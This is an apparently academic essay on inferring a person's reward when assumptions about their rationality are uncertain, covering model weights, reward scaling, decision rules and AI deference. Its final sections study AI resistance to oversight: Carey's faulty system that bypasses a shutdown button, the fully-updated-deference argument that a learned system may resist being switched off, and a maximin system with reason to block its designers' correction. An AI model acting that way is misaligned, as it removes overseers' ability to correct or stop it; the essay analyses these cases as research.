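In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell prove that observers can learn more from a person's decisions when that person is unsure of the facts. The result is theoretical, so there is no recovered reward to score. Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a patient who is well and 1 − c the loss from not treating one who is ill. If the chance of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c·(1 − q) with treatment and (1 − c)·q without it, so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c.

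If the doctor treats everyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 20% and nobody below it, then her threshold c is 0.2, and she regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If tests showed for certain who was ill, doctors with very different priorities would all make the same decisions. The number of decisions an observer needs to estimate c is proportional to 1/(p·ε), where ε is the required precision and p is the density of cases near the threshold. With chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes on the order of 100 decisions to find c to within 0.01.

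Laidlaw and Russell do not always require the doctor to be optimal. She may ignore a test result, for example, as long as she makes the best use of everything else. An observer who knows what she ignores can recalculate each patient's chance without it and look for the threshold again. They prove that an observer who has only a list of what she might be ignoring can sometimes still recover c, if a further smoothness condition holds.

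The observer must also know how likely each patient is to be ill, given the evidence, and may infer the wrong c if the doctor's beliefs about this are false. Suppose she overestimates every small chance by a factor of two and treats when she believes the chance is at least 40%. She then treats patients whose true chance is at least 20%. The observer infers a c of 0.2 instead of 0.4, because her decisions look optimal for someone with different priorities.

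### Experiments closest to model averaging

None of these experiments compares multiple-prior averaging with either of the models it combines. Evans and colleagues average over several kinds of people but use a single prior, so the resulting probabilities do not show how much they depend on that prior. Shah and colleagues compare ways of choosing one behavioural model and one reward for each task.

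*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the set-identified version of the method. It assumes that several people want the same thing and that the observer knows an upper limit on how much reward each person loses through poor choices. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and the observer keeps those that satisfy all the limits. The observer doesn't need a formula for noise, but the limits have to be true.

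Suppose the person who picks A over B 73% of the time loses at most 0.3 per choice on average. If A is better, she loses 0.27 times the difference on average, so A can be better by at most 1.11. If B is better, she loses 0.73 times the difference, so B can be better by at most 0.41. A second person with the same preferences who picks A 90% of the time and loses at most 0.1 on average would lower these limits to 1 and 0.11. A difference of 0 always remains possible, because someone who is indifferent loses nothing whatever they pick, so limits on losses cannot by themselves show that A is better.

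Kim and colleagues prove that their set can become almost exactly right, while two common methods that select a single reward function keep a fixed error. One method uses maximum entropy with a different β for each person, and the other fits a Bradley–Terry model to a ranking of the demonstrators. Experiments in a grid world and with a language model agreed with the theory. This is evidence that keeping a set can be safer than using a false model to select one reward function, but Kim and colleagues did not test averaging the set with such a model. In the example with only the first person, averaging the range from −0.41 to 1.11 with model P's estimate of 1 would give a breakdown weight of about 0.29 for the conclusion that the mean of Δ is positive.

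Researchers could test this averaging with simulated people whose true rewards they know. They could give some no default and others a default between −2 and 2, then count how often the average leads to the wrong option. The result would depend on how many of each kind the researchers included, and the simulation could not show how common those kinds are among real people.

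## What does a weight on a rationality assumption mean?

In a simulation where 60% of the people have no default, the correct weight on model P for a person picked at random is 0.6. For a real commuter, the meaning of a 0.6 weight is less clear. An observer might mean there is a 60% chance that reward alone determines how often the commuter takes each road, which is a claim about his psychology. Or the observer might be 60% confident that the commuter's choices show what is good for him and are not mistakes, which is a value judgement.

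### Weights as claims about psychology

If P and S are claims about psychology, a weight is an ordinary credence, and evidence can raise or lower it. An experiment that changes what a screen highlights might provide useful evidence. The weights can also be well or badly calibrated. If they are well calibrated, then among many people for whom the observer gives P a weight of 0.6, about 60% will have no default.

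Taken literally, P requires a default of exactly zero, which probably nobody has. The weight makes more sense as the probability that the default is too small to matter. An observer who ignores any default between −0.1 and 0.1 accepts an error of at most 0.1 in P's estimate of Δ.

The observer could also express trust in P with a prior that concentrates η around 0. Giacomini and colleagues contrast their weights with a method like this, proposed by Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide in 2004, in which more trust in an economic theory means a tighter prior around its predictions. An observer with a tight prior on η thinks large defaults are very unlikely, whereas one who gives P a weight of 0.6 thinks the default is probably negligible but could be anywhere between −2 and 2 if it isn't.

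Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which only the psychological process distinguishes two opposite rewards. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want to win money and have relied on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that he had the better hand. An observer who could follow her reasoning would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and could then tell which reward she was pursuing. A weight on either explanation is therefore a credence in a fact about her reasoning, although the observer would still have to work out which parts of her brain activity represent the cards and which represent Bob.

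### Weights as claims about mistakes

Now suppose the observer knows exactly how the commuter chooses. Travel time and comfort add −1 to the log-odds of taking the motorway, and familiarity adds 2, so the log-odds are 1. If he values familiarity, the motorway is better for him by 1. If familiarity is only a habit that biases his choice, the back road is better by 1. Two people could agree about every step of his decision and still disagree about which road is better for him.

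Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar case, in which someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. She may be acting rationally on a new desire, or the advertisement may have overridden what she really wants. Both descriptions predict the purchase. They say that an influence overrides a person's reward function when it leads her to act in ways that are bad according to that function. We can't use this definition to choose between the two descriptions, because each gives her a different reward function.

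They see their impossibility theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. Calling a choice a mistake means saying that the person should have chosen differently, and a record of behaviour contains no such statements. If Hume is right, even unlimited choice data cannot justify a weight on a claim about mistakes unless the observer adds a value judgement.

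One reply is that people often agree about which choices are mistakes, and that this is evidence. Their judgements are direct evidence if a choice is a mistake because people would consider it one after careful thought. But if something else makes it a mistake, their judgements are evidence only if people are good at recognising mistakes, and agreement alone doesn't show that they are.

Agreement is also hard to turn into a weight. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people think the commuter is wrong to rely on familiarity, and that the observer starts with even odds. If each person judges independently and is right 60% of the time, the odds that the commuter is wrong rise to more than 30 billion to one. If they all took their opinion from the same source, it counts as one opinion, and the probability is 60%. The observer could instead use 0.8, the share of people who hold this view, but the weight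 would then be the result of a vote rather than a credence.

The judgements are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. They conclude that any division of behaviour into wants and mistakes partly reflects who made the division and how they were asked. Asking the commuter whether he is making a mistake therefore doesn't solve the problem.

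*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more systematic assumption, *resource rationality*, which treats apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and thinking power. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. The observer then treats a person's decision as stronger evidence of what they want if they thought about it for longer. This would rule out the commuter who hates arriving early and plans backwards, because limited thinking power doesn't explain why he would reliably achieve what he hates. The assumption is promising, but it doesn't avoid Hume's argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that its appeal is partly normative, since it interprets people as trying to act rationally.

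### What a weight says when models overlap

Whether a weight is an exact probability also depends on how the models relate to each other. In their 2020 draft, Giacomini and colleagues distinguish three such relationships. Here, model P is *nested* in S, meaning that S contains P as a special case, so a weight of 0.6 on P is only a lower bound on the credibility of there being no default.

If the models exclude each other, the weight is an ordinary probability. Suppose the default is between 1 and 2 if P is false, perhaps because A was already ticked on a form. For a person who picks A 73% of the time, Δ would then be between −1 and 0. With a weight of 0.6 on P, the probability of no default is exactly 0.6, and the mean of Δ is between 0.2 and 0.6.

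Models can also overlap without one containing the other. Suppose the alternative allows any default between −2 and 2 but requires Δ to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The alternative is then compatible with no default only if the log-odds are also in that range. If the observer gives this a 30% chance under the alternative, the credibility of no default lies between 0.6 and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

An observer should therefore decide exactly what the alternative is before choosing a weight. The answer to "How likely is it that there is no default?" is a probability, while a weight on P in an average with S sets only a minimum for that probability. With more models, an assumption's minimum credibility is the total weight of the models that impose it. Giacomini and colleagues average four economic models with a weight of 0.25 each. Two of the four assume that output does not react to interest rates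 within the same quarter, so this assumption has a credibility of at least 0.5.

### When the weights are ambiguous too

Giacomini and colleagues admit that they have no normative argument for keeping every prior for the default while giving each model an exact weight. They defend this choice by appealing to how economists work. Researchers usually argue that a strong assumption is credible, so they should be able to say roughly how credible it is, but when their assumptions leave a range of answers, they report the range. This defence is reasonable for a claim such as whether prices react within three months, but less convincing for claims about mistakes, where it may be unclear what would make one weight more accurate than another.

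Giacomini and colleagues let the user decide whether to treat the weights as ambiguous. When P is nested in S, allowing every weight from 0 to 1 gives the same range as S alone. If the models exclude each other, allowing every weight can give a wider range than either model does. With the default of 0 or between 1 and 2, the mean of Δ could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

Data can still change a narrower range of weights. In the price example, if the weight on the strict model, in which the person usually picks the cheaper item, starts between 0.4 and 0.7, and her choices multiply the odds in that model's favour by 4, the range becomes 0.73 to 0.90. But a range of 0 to 1 stays the same after any finite number of choices that both models can produce, because it includes observers who start out certain of one model, and they stay certain.

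### Near-duplicate models

Giacomini and colleagues suggest equal weights as a natural starting point, but the result depends on how finely the observer divides up the explanations. Suppose one version of S attributes the default to habit, another attributes it to how noticeable A is, and both allow any value between −2 and 2. Equal weights then give P only one third, and the mean of Δ ranges from −0.33 to 2.33, compared with 0 to 2 for P and a single S. Or the observer could list P twice, once for people who choose carelessly and once for people who have reasons the observer can't see, since the Boltzmann formula covers both. With two copies of P and one of S, the mean ranges from 0.33 to 1.67, which favours A across the whole range.

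*Dilution Priors* (George, 2010) shows how severe this distortion can become. Suppose statistical models predict an outcome from different sets of ten variables, nine of which are almost identical. If every set counts as a separate model with equal weight, the model with only the distinct variable gets a weight of 1/1,024, compared with 1/4 if the nine are treated as one variable. Adding more near-copies can make its weight as small as one likes, even if it is the true model.

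*Dilution* divides the weight of a group of similar models among its members. One version, which George credits to J. M. Steele, makes a model's weight proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Three models equally distant from each other receive 1/3 each. As two of them become identical, the weights approach 1/2 for the distinct model and 1/4 for each copy. This would give P a weight of 1/2 against the two versions of S, as if the observer had listed S once.

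The observer still has to decide how to measure distance. George suggests comparing the data that the models predict, but P and S predict the same choices if they share a prior over the log-odds. The distance between them would then be zero, and the method would treat them as duplicates even though they disagree about the reward. For reward inference, it makes more sense to compare what the models imply about Δ, but then an implausible model can gain weight by being unusual. Suppose three models put Δ at 1, 1.2 and −1, and the last one assumes the person plans backwards. The sums of each model's distances to the other two are 2.2, 2.4 and 4.2, so the backwards-planning model gets 48% of the weight.

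Dilution is therefore best for removing obvious copies when the observer has no better information. It should not override evidence that habit and salience are both common. George also advises against using it to compare two models directly, because their relative strength shouldn't depend on whether someone has added a third model.

### Do the models measure the same reward?

Even well-chosen weights don't help if the models' rewards are in different units. Suppose two models each have a weight of one half, and one treats a person's choices among A, B and C as deliberate while the other treats them as largely habitual.

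| Option | Reward, deliberate model | Reward, habit model | Average | Average after rescaling each model to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 0.9 | 2.45 | 0.65 |

Averaging the raw values favours A, and averaging the rescaled values favours C. Within a single model the choice of scale is harmless, because rescaling does not change the ranking. But when the observer averages the two models, the scale determines how much influence each one has. If we multiply the habit model's rewards by k, A has the highest average when k is below about 6.7, C when k is between 6.7 and 40, and B when k is above 40.

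The same problem can arise when both models fit the same choices. For a person who picks A 73% of the time, P gives Δ = 1. A rival model with β = 0.1 and a default of 1.3 gives Δ = −3. With equal weights, the average is −1, which favours B. If the observer sets β to 1 in both models, the rival's Δ becomes −0.3 and the average becomes 0.35, which favours A. The average of −1 is right if the rival model is meant to describe a person who responds only a tenth as strongly to the same reward. If β = 0.1 is just a convention for setting the scale, there is no reason to prefer −1 to 0.35.

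One way to set a common scale is to give each model the same range of values, as in the last column of the table. Ted Lockhart proposed this in 2000 for people who are uncertain between moral theories. One problem is that a model in which the person is almost indifferent has as much influence as one in which the choice matters enormously. The result can also depend on an option that neither model favours. Suppose we add option D, with a reward of 0 in the deliberate model and −1 in the habit model. After rescaling, A averages 0.75 and C averages 0.675, so adding D changes the winner from C to A.

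Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have argued for giving each theory the same variance instead. This treats the models more evenly when one of them has a single extreme value, but the result still depends on which options the observer includes. In this example, equal variance also favours C when D is left out and A when D is included.

Expressing rewards in a familiar unit, such as minutes of travel time, is more informative. Suppose that saving ten minutes is worth 5 in the deliberate model and 0.5 in the habit model. Measured in ten-minute savings, the rewards are 2, 0 and 0.8 in the deliberate model and 0, 2 and 1.8 in the habit model, so C has the highest average. This works if a minute matters equally to the person under both models, which is plausible when the models differ only on the psychology of her other choices. If they also differ on whether she is wrong to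 care about saving time, minutes are no longer a neutral unit.

The observer could avoid units by asking only how likely one option is to be better than another. In this example, every comparison is then a tie, because the deliberate model ranks the options A, C, B and the habit model ranks them B, C, A. Without a common scale, the observer cannot take into account that C is a good compromise.

The models may not even measure the same kind of thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that researchers use "reward" to mean how desirable something is in itself, how useful it is for getting something else, a biological learning signal, or a goal. If one model measures how much a woman enjoys living at the coast and another includes how useful the move is for her career, no conversion factor makes the two numbers comparable. Both models have to define reward in the same way before the observer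 averages them.

### There may be no single reward

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a person may have no single reward function to find. They describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. She may not prefer either country, yet not consider them equally good. They call this a *preferential gap* and cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have such gaps.

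A gap is different from indifference. If she were indifferent, a small bonus for moving to one of the countries would make it the better choice, but with a gap she may still have no preference. If she picks each country half of the time with or without the bonus, an observer who uses the Boltzmann formula will wrongly conclude that the countries are equally good and that she isn't paying attention.

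Some decision theorists answer that a rational person would have no gaps, because others could exploit them by offering her a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing recent work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Even if gaps were irrational, real people could still have them.

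The best reply is that a single reward can be a good approximation for a limited purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this themselves for everyday decisions such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. The commuter's choice of road is one such decision. The reply is much weaker for decisions about where to live or what career to pursue.

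In those cases, the person may still have to work out what their reward is. *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* describes a conversation in which an AI system asks someone what they really want, and they answer "money" and say they are sure. If the system assumes that people know their true reward, it will pursue money. If it assumes that people have only partial views of what they want, it will ask further questions, such as whether they would want the money if they couldn't spend it and everyone despised them. A weight on P could then be the probability that, after such questions, the person would endorse the preferences inferred under P. But if the order of the questions changes what the person endorses, there may be no single outcome to assign a probability to.

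An observer can also allow for gaps directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention rewards made up of several numbers or an interval. Such an interval looks like the range under model S, but under S, Δ has one true value that the observer doesn't know, whereas an interval that represents a gap reflects the person's own unresolved values. Averaging the interval for a gap with P would narrow it and could suggest a preference that she doesn't have.

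Suppose the observer instead gives P a weight of 0.5, S a weight of 0.3 and the possibility of a gap a weight of 0.2. If the person picks A 73% of the time, the probability that A is better for her is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the probability that B is better is between 0 and 0.3. The remaining probability is that neither is better. These probabilities make sense even if she has a gap, but the mean of Δ does not, because Δ then has no value to average.

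## How should a system act on the averaged beliefs?

Suppose an AI system assists the person who picks A over B 73% of the time. She normally gets B. The system can leave B in place, which is worth 0, or supply A instead, which is worth Δ. It can also ask her which option is better for her, but the delay and bother of asking reduce the value of the result by 0.2. Assume for now that her answer reveals Δ exactly, so the system can then supply the better option.

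With weight w on model P, the mean of Δ again lies between 2w − 1 and 3 − 2w. When w is below 0.5, supplying A does more good than harm under some of the averaged posteriors and more harm than good under others, so the range doesn't determine whether the system should supply A.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) calls this a decision under *ambiguity*, a term it traces to Manski, because even unlimited data might not show which action is best. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that in a large class of such problems every decision rule is *admissible*, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. In those problems, ruling out inadmissible rules doesn't narrow the options, so the system needs a further principle to choose a rule.

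### Rules for choosing an action

The most familiar principle is to adopt one prior and choose the action with the highest *expected value*. With *maximin*, the system keeps all the posteriors, rates each action by its lowest expected value under any of them, and chooses the action with the highest rating.

Manski and others use *minimax regret* for problems of this kind. The regret of an action is how far it falls short of the best option for someone who knew Δ. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, calculate the regret for each state of the world and then average it under each posterior. Their rule chooses the action whose largest average regret across the posteriors is smallest.

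| Action | Expected value, even prior on η | Lowest expected value | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply A | 1 | 2w − 1 | 1 − w |
| Leave B | 0 | 0 | 3 − 2w |
| Ask | 0.925 − 0.125w | w − 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the even prior, the system supplies A at every w. Under maximin, it leaves B when w is below 0.2, asks when w is between 0.2 and 0.8, and supplies A when w is above 0.8. Under minimax regret, it asks when w is below 0.8 and supplies A when w is above 0.8.

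The last threshold depends on the definition of regret. If the system instead compares each action with the best action under the same posterior, chosen without knowing Δ, it supplies A once w is above 0.6.

### Arguments for and against each rule

If a system really holds a single prior, maximising expected value is the best policy by its own beliefs. The same rule can be used to calculate how much information is worth. With the even prior, A is worse than B a quarter of the time under S, by an average of 0.5 in those cases, so asking prevents an expected loss of 0.125 × (1 − w), which is always less than 0.2.

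The objection is that there may be no good reason for choosing the prior. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022) point out in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* that in such problems the decision depends on the prior even with unlimited data. For example, if the prior is uniform over the odds multiplier exp(η) instead of over η, the system asks whenever w is below about 0.47.

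Christensen and colleagues therefore take the worst case over quantities the data cannot identify, and average over the sampling error in the rest. Suppose the person picked A 90 times out of 100 and the system gives P no weight. At the best estimate of the log-odds, about 2.2, A is better even if the default is as large as S allows, so supplying A seems to carry no regret. Averaging over the sampling error raises the regret to about 0.06, which is still well below the penalty for asking, so the system supplies A.

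Maximin gives a guarantee under every prior in the set, which is attractive when mistakes are serious. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats the common complaint that maximin is unreasonably pessimistic. According to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), Manski showed in 2004 that, in a standard randomised experiment, maximin leads to the same decision whatever the data.

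Maximin also needs a zero point for reward, but choices reveal only differences in reward. If the person normally got A, keeping A would be worth 0 and switching to B would be worth −Δ. At w = 0.1, maximin would then keep A, although it keeps B when B is the default. The system would make opposite decisions despite having the same beliefs about the same person. Minimax regret avoids this because it uses only differences.

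Under minimax regret, adding an option that the system does not choose can change its choice between two others, as Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose the system gives P no weight and cannot ask. Supplying A then has a maximum regret of 1 and leaving B has a maximum regret of 3, so the system supplies A. Now add an option C that is worth 3 if Δ is −1 and −10 otherwise. The maximum regret of supplying A rises to 4, because C is worth 4 more than A when Δ is −1. The maximum regret is still 3 for leaving B and is 13 for C, so the system leaves B.

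The rule may also recommend choosing at random. Without C, supplying A with probability 3/4 limits the expected regret to 0.75 whether Δ is −1 or 3. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show that randomising can be the only optimal choice, even once the data are known. This is easier to accept for a government that can give a treatment to three quarters of a population than for an assistant with one person to help. In the example, asking loses only 0.2 and is better than any random choice.

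Minimax regret seems the most defensible of the three rules for choosing between A and B, unless there is real evidence about defaults. In that case, expected value makes better use of the evidence.

### What recent guarantees cover

*Producing Policy Recommendations* describes a 2025 result by Yata that finds minimax-regret rules for finite samples in a general class of partially identified problems. The guarantee concerns the worst case among the possibilities the model allows, so it is only as good as the bounds chosen, such as −2 and 2 for the default.

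Kim and colleagues use declared limits on how much reward each demonstrator loses, and prove a guarantee for a whole set of reward functions. They scale rewards to sum to 1 and describe behaviour by how often each action occurs in each state. Suppose some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is within 0.1 of the truly best behaviour, adding up all the differences in frequency, and the limits on their losses average 0.05. Then under every reward function in the set, the truly best behaviour falls short of that function's optimum by at most 0.15. A second theorem covers cases where no demonstrator comes close to the truly best behaviour, if their mistakes are varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards.

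This gives limited guidance on how to act, because the set always includes a reward function that assigns everything the same value, and a system that maximised it could do anything. Kim and colleagues therefore need further criteria to pick a useful reward function from the set.

A system could also act only when an option is better under every model that fits the data. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply this standard to the related problem of predicting what an AI agent will do in new conditions. They assume that the agent knows the effects of its decisions in familiar conditions and maximises a known measure of success between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent chooses between two treatments for patients who now also take a drug that alters their blood pressure. The agent could believe that one treatment's advantage over the other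 is anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so observers can't rule out either choice. Under the same standard, a system couldn't recommend either A or B unless the person picked A more than about 88% of the time.

### Interpreting the answer

The system also needs a behavioural model to interpret the person's answer. Suppose she names the worse option with probability e, however large the difference between the options, and the system does what she says. The lowest expected value of asking falls from w − 0.2 to w − 0.2 − e. Under maximin, the system then asks only when w is between 0.2 + e and 0.8 − e. With e = 0.1, that range is 0.3 to 0.7. Once e reaches 0.3, asking is never the best action.

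If the default affects her answer in the same way as her choices, asking is useless. She will say "A" 73% of the time whatever Δ is, so the system will have given up 0.2 for an answer that is no more informative than another choice.

Not knowing how reliable she is can be even worse. Suppose the system knows that A is worth 1 to 60% of people like her and −1 to the other 40%. Without asking, it supplies A, which has an expected value of 0.2. Now suppose it can hear her answer for free but doesn't know how often such people name the option that is better for them. An answer of "A" means that A is better if they always do, and worse if they never do. After either answer, the probability that A is better could be anything from 0 to 1. Under maximin, the system then values A at −1 and leaves B in place, so it does better without hearing her answer.

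Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives this aversion to information as one reason an AI agent with imprecise beliefs might not consult people. The system in the example could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to supply A whatever she says. With a single prior, the best plan made in advance always matches the best decision after hearing the answer. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues find that under minimax regret, too, the plan and the later decision generally differ once there are many priors. Designers therefore have to specify both which rule the system applies and when it applies it.

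### Leaving the decision to the person

Instead of asking for information, a system can propose an action and let the person veto it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that can carry out a plan worth U to a person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait. If π(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, the robot's gain from waiting is

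E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0).

They prove that waiting is never worse if the person is rational and so allows the plan exactly when it is good for her. Waiting is strictly better if the robot also thinks that U could be either positive or negative. Neth retells an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks that every value to her from −40 to 60 is equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. Proposing it first has an expected value of 18, because Alice accepts 60% of the time and then gains 30 on average.

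People who make mistakes weaken this incentive. For a noisily rational person and a bell-shaped belief about U with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C),

where C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The slope π′ measures how strongly her approval responds to the value of the plan. The first term is therefore large when the robot is uncertain and the person discriminates well, and the second is what it would cost if she overruled the robot at random. A car driving a toddler to preschool, for instance, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

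When the system is already confident, even a very small rate of human error is enough to make deferring worse than acting. If the value of the hotel is spread evenly from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and waiting for a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. Neth calculates that the assistant should book without asking if Alice gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time. He also distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning from her answer. At an error rate of 2%, hearing her answer would do no harm, but the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said.

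Deference is less useful under Model S than under noise alone. If she vetoes A the way she has been choosing, she lets it through 73% of the time whatever Δ is. Waiting is then worth 0.73 times as much as supplying A, so it is never better than the better of supplying A and leaving B. Deference helps only if her veto responds to Δ in a way that her earlier choices did not, perhaps because she thinks about the veto for longer.

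Designers might try to strengthen deference by making a system more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this reduces the system's value to the person, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the system can choose from.

### When the system's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's reward from her orders and maximises the posterior mean. If its model is right, the second robot does at least as well on average. It does better unless the person is perfectly rational, and all of that advantage comes from when it disobeys.

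The advantage can disappear if the model is wrong. In simulations where the robot didn't know about some features that mattered to the person, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When its model included irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than it would have with the right model and still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer models with too many features to models with too few.

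A wrong β changes what a Bayesian robot does, because it changes how much weight the robot gives the orders relative to the prior. It doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses only the reward function under which the orders are most likely, since a different β only rescales that function. Such a robot also follows the person's first order whenever some reward function in its model makes that order best.

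Milli and colleagues use this property to detect missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often it would have obeyed if it had instead acted on a reward function fitted to a single order. If this share is clearly below 100%, the model can't explain some of the orders, and the robot keeps obeying. The test is sensible, but model P would pass it even if the person picked A because it was the default.

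Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error can remove the incentive to defer. In his game, a risky action brings 2 − 52θ and a safe one brings 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One system in ten has a sign error and calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. In the 5% of cases where the system is faulty and θ is 1, the risky action brings −50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5, more than the other cases can make up.

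Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty system has no incentive to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which yields 1 with a sound system and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty system will bypass the button if it can. Carey's examples show that a guarantee based on uncertainty about the reward doesn't cover mistakes in how the designers specified that uncertainty. They don't show how common such failures would be, because Carey chose simple errors that would cause damage.

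### After the system has finished learning

Another objection applies even without programming errors. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a system which can learn what people want by observing them does better to keep running, learn as much as possible and then act on what it has learned than to let them switch it off. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it may resist being switched off from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response by Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to Russell's research group at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, use those sources and then decide for itself.

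One reply is that a system that learns the person's true reward will do what is good for her, so nobody needs to switch it off. The objection therefore matters most when the system settles on the wrong reward.

The system may remain uncertain about a person's goal even if she is perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is the only best choice under her true goal but one of two equally good choices under another. If the system starts with even odds and sees her take that action, the probability of the true goal rises only to two thirds. The paper proposes that the person choose actions that teach the system her goal, and that the system interpret them as teaching. It sets out conditions under which this leads to an optimal solution of the longer interaction.

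With P and S, the weights end where they started. A system with a single prior won't always defer, even if it can never resolve its uncertainty. As *Problem of fully updated deference* points out, the system averages over any uncertainty that no observation can resolve, then acts as if it had one fixed reward function. With the even prior on η, it therefore supplies A at every w.

Maximin and minimax regret don't average over the uncertainty. At w = 0.5, both rules recommend asking her, even after a million choices, as long as her answer would reveal Δ. If it would not, neither rule gives a reason to ask. Minimax regret then recommends supplying A, or supplying it with probability 3/4 if w is below 0.5. Maximin recommends supplying A when w is above 0.5 and leaving B when it is below, so a maximin system with little trust in P acts cautiously but doesn't defer to her.

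Fixed weights also make the system harder to correct. Suppose it uses maximin with w = 0.9, and its designers decide that w should be 0.1. With the new weight, it would leave B in place, which is worth 0. Under its current beliefs, supplying A is worth at least 0.8 on average, so it has a reason to prevent the change unless it treats the designers' decision as evidence about the default. No record of her choices between A and B could settle the disagreement.
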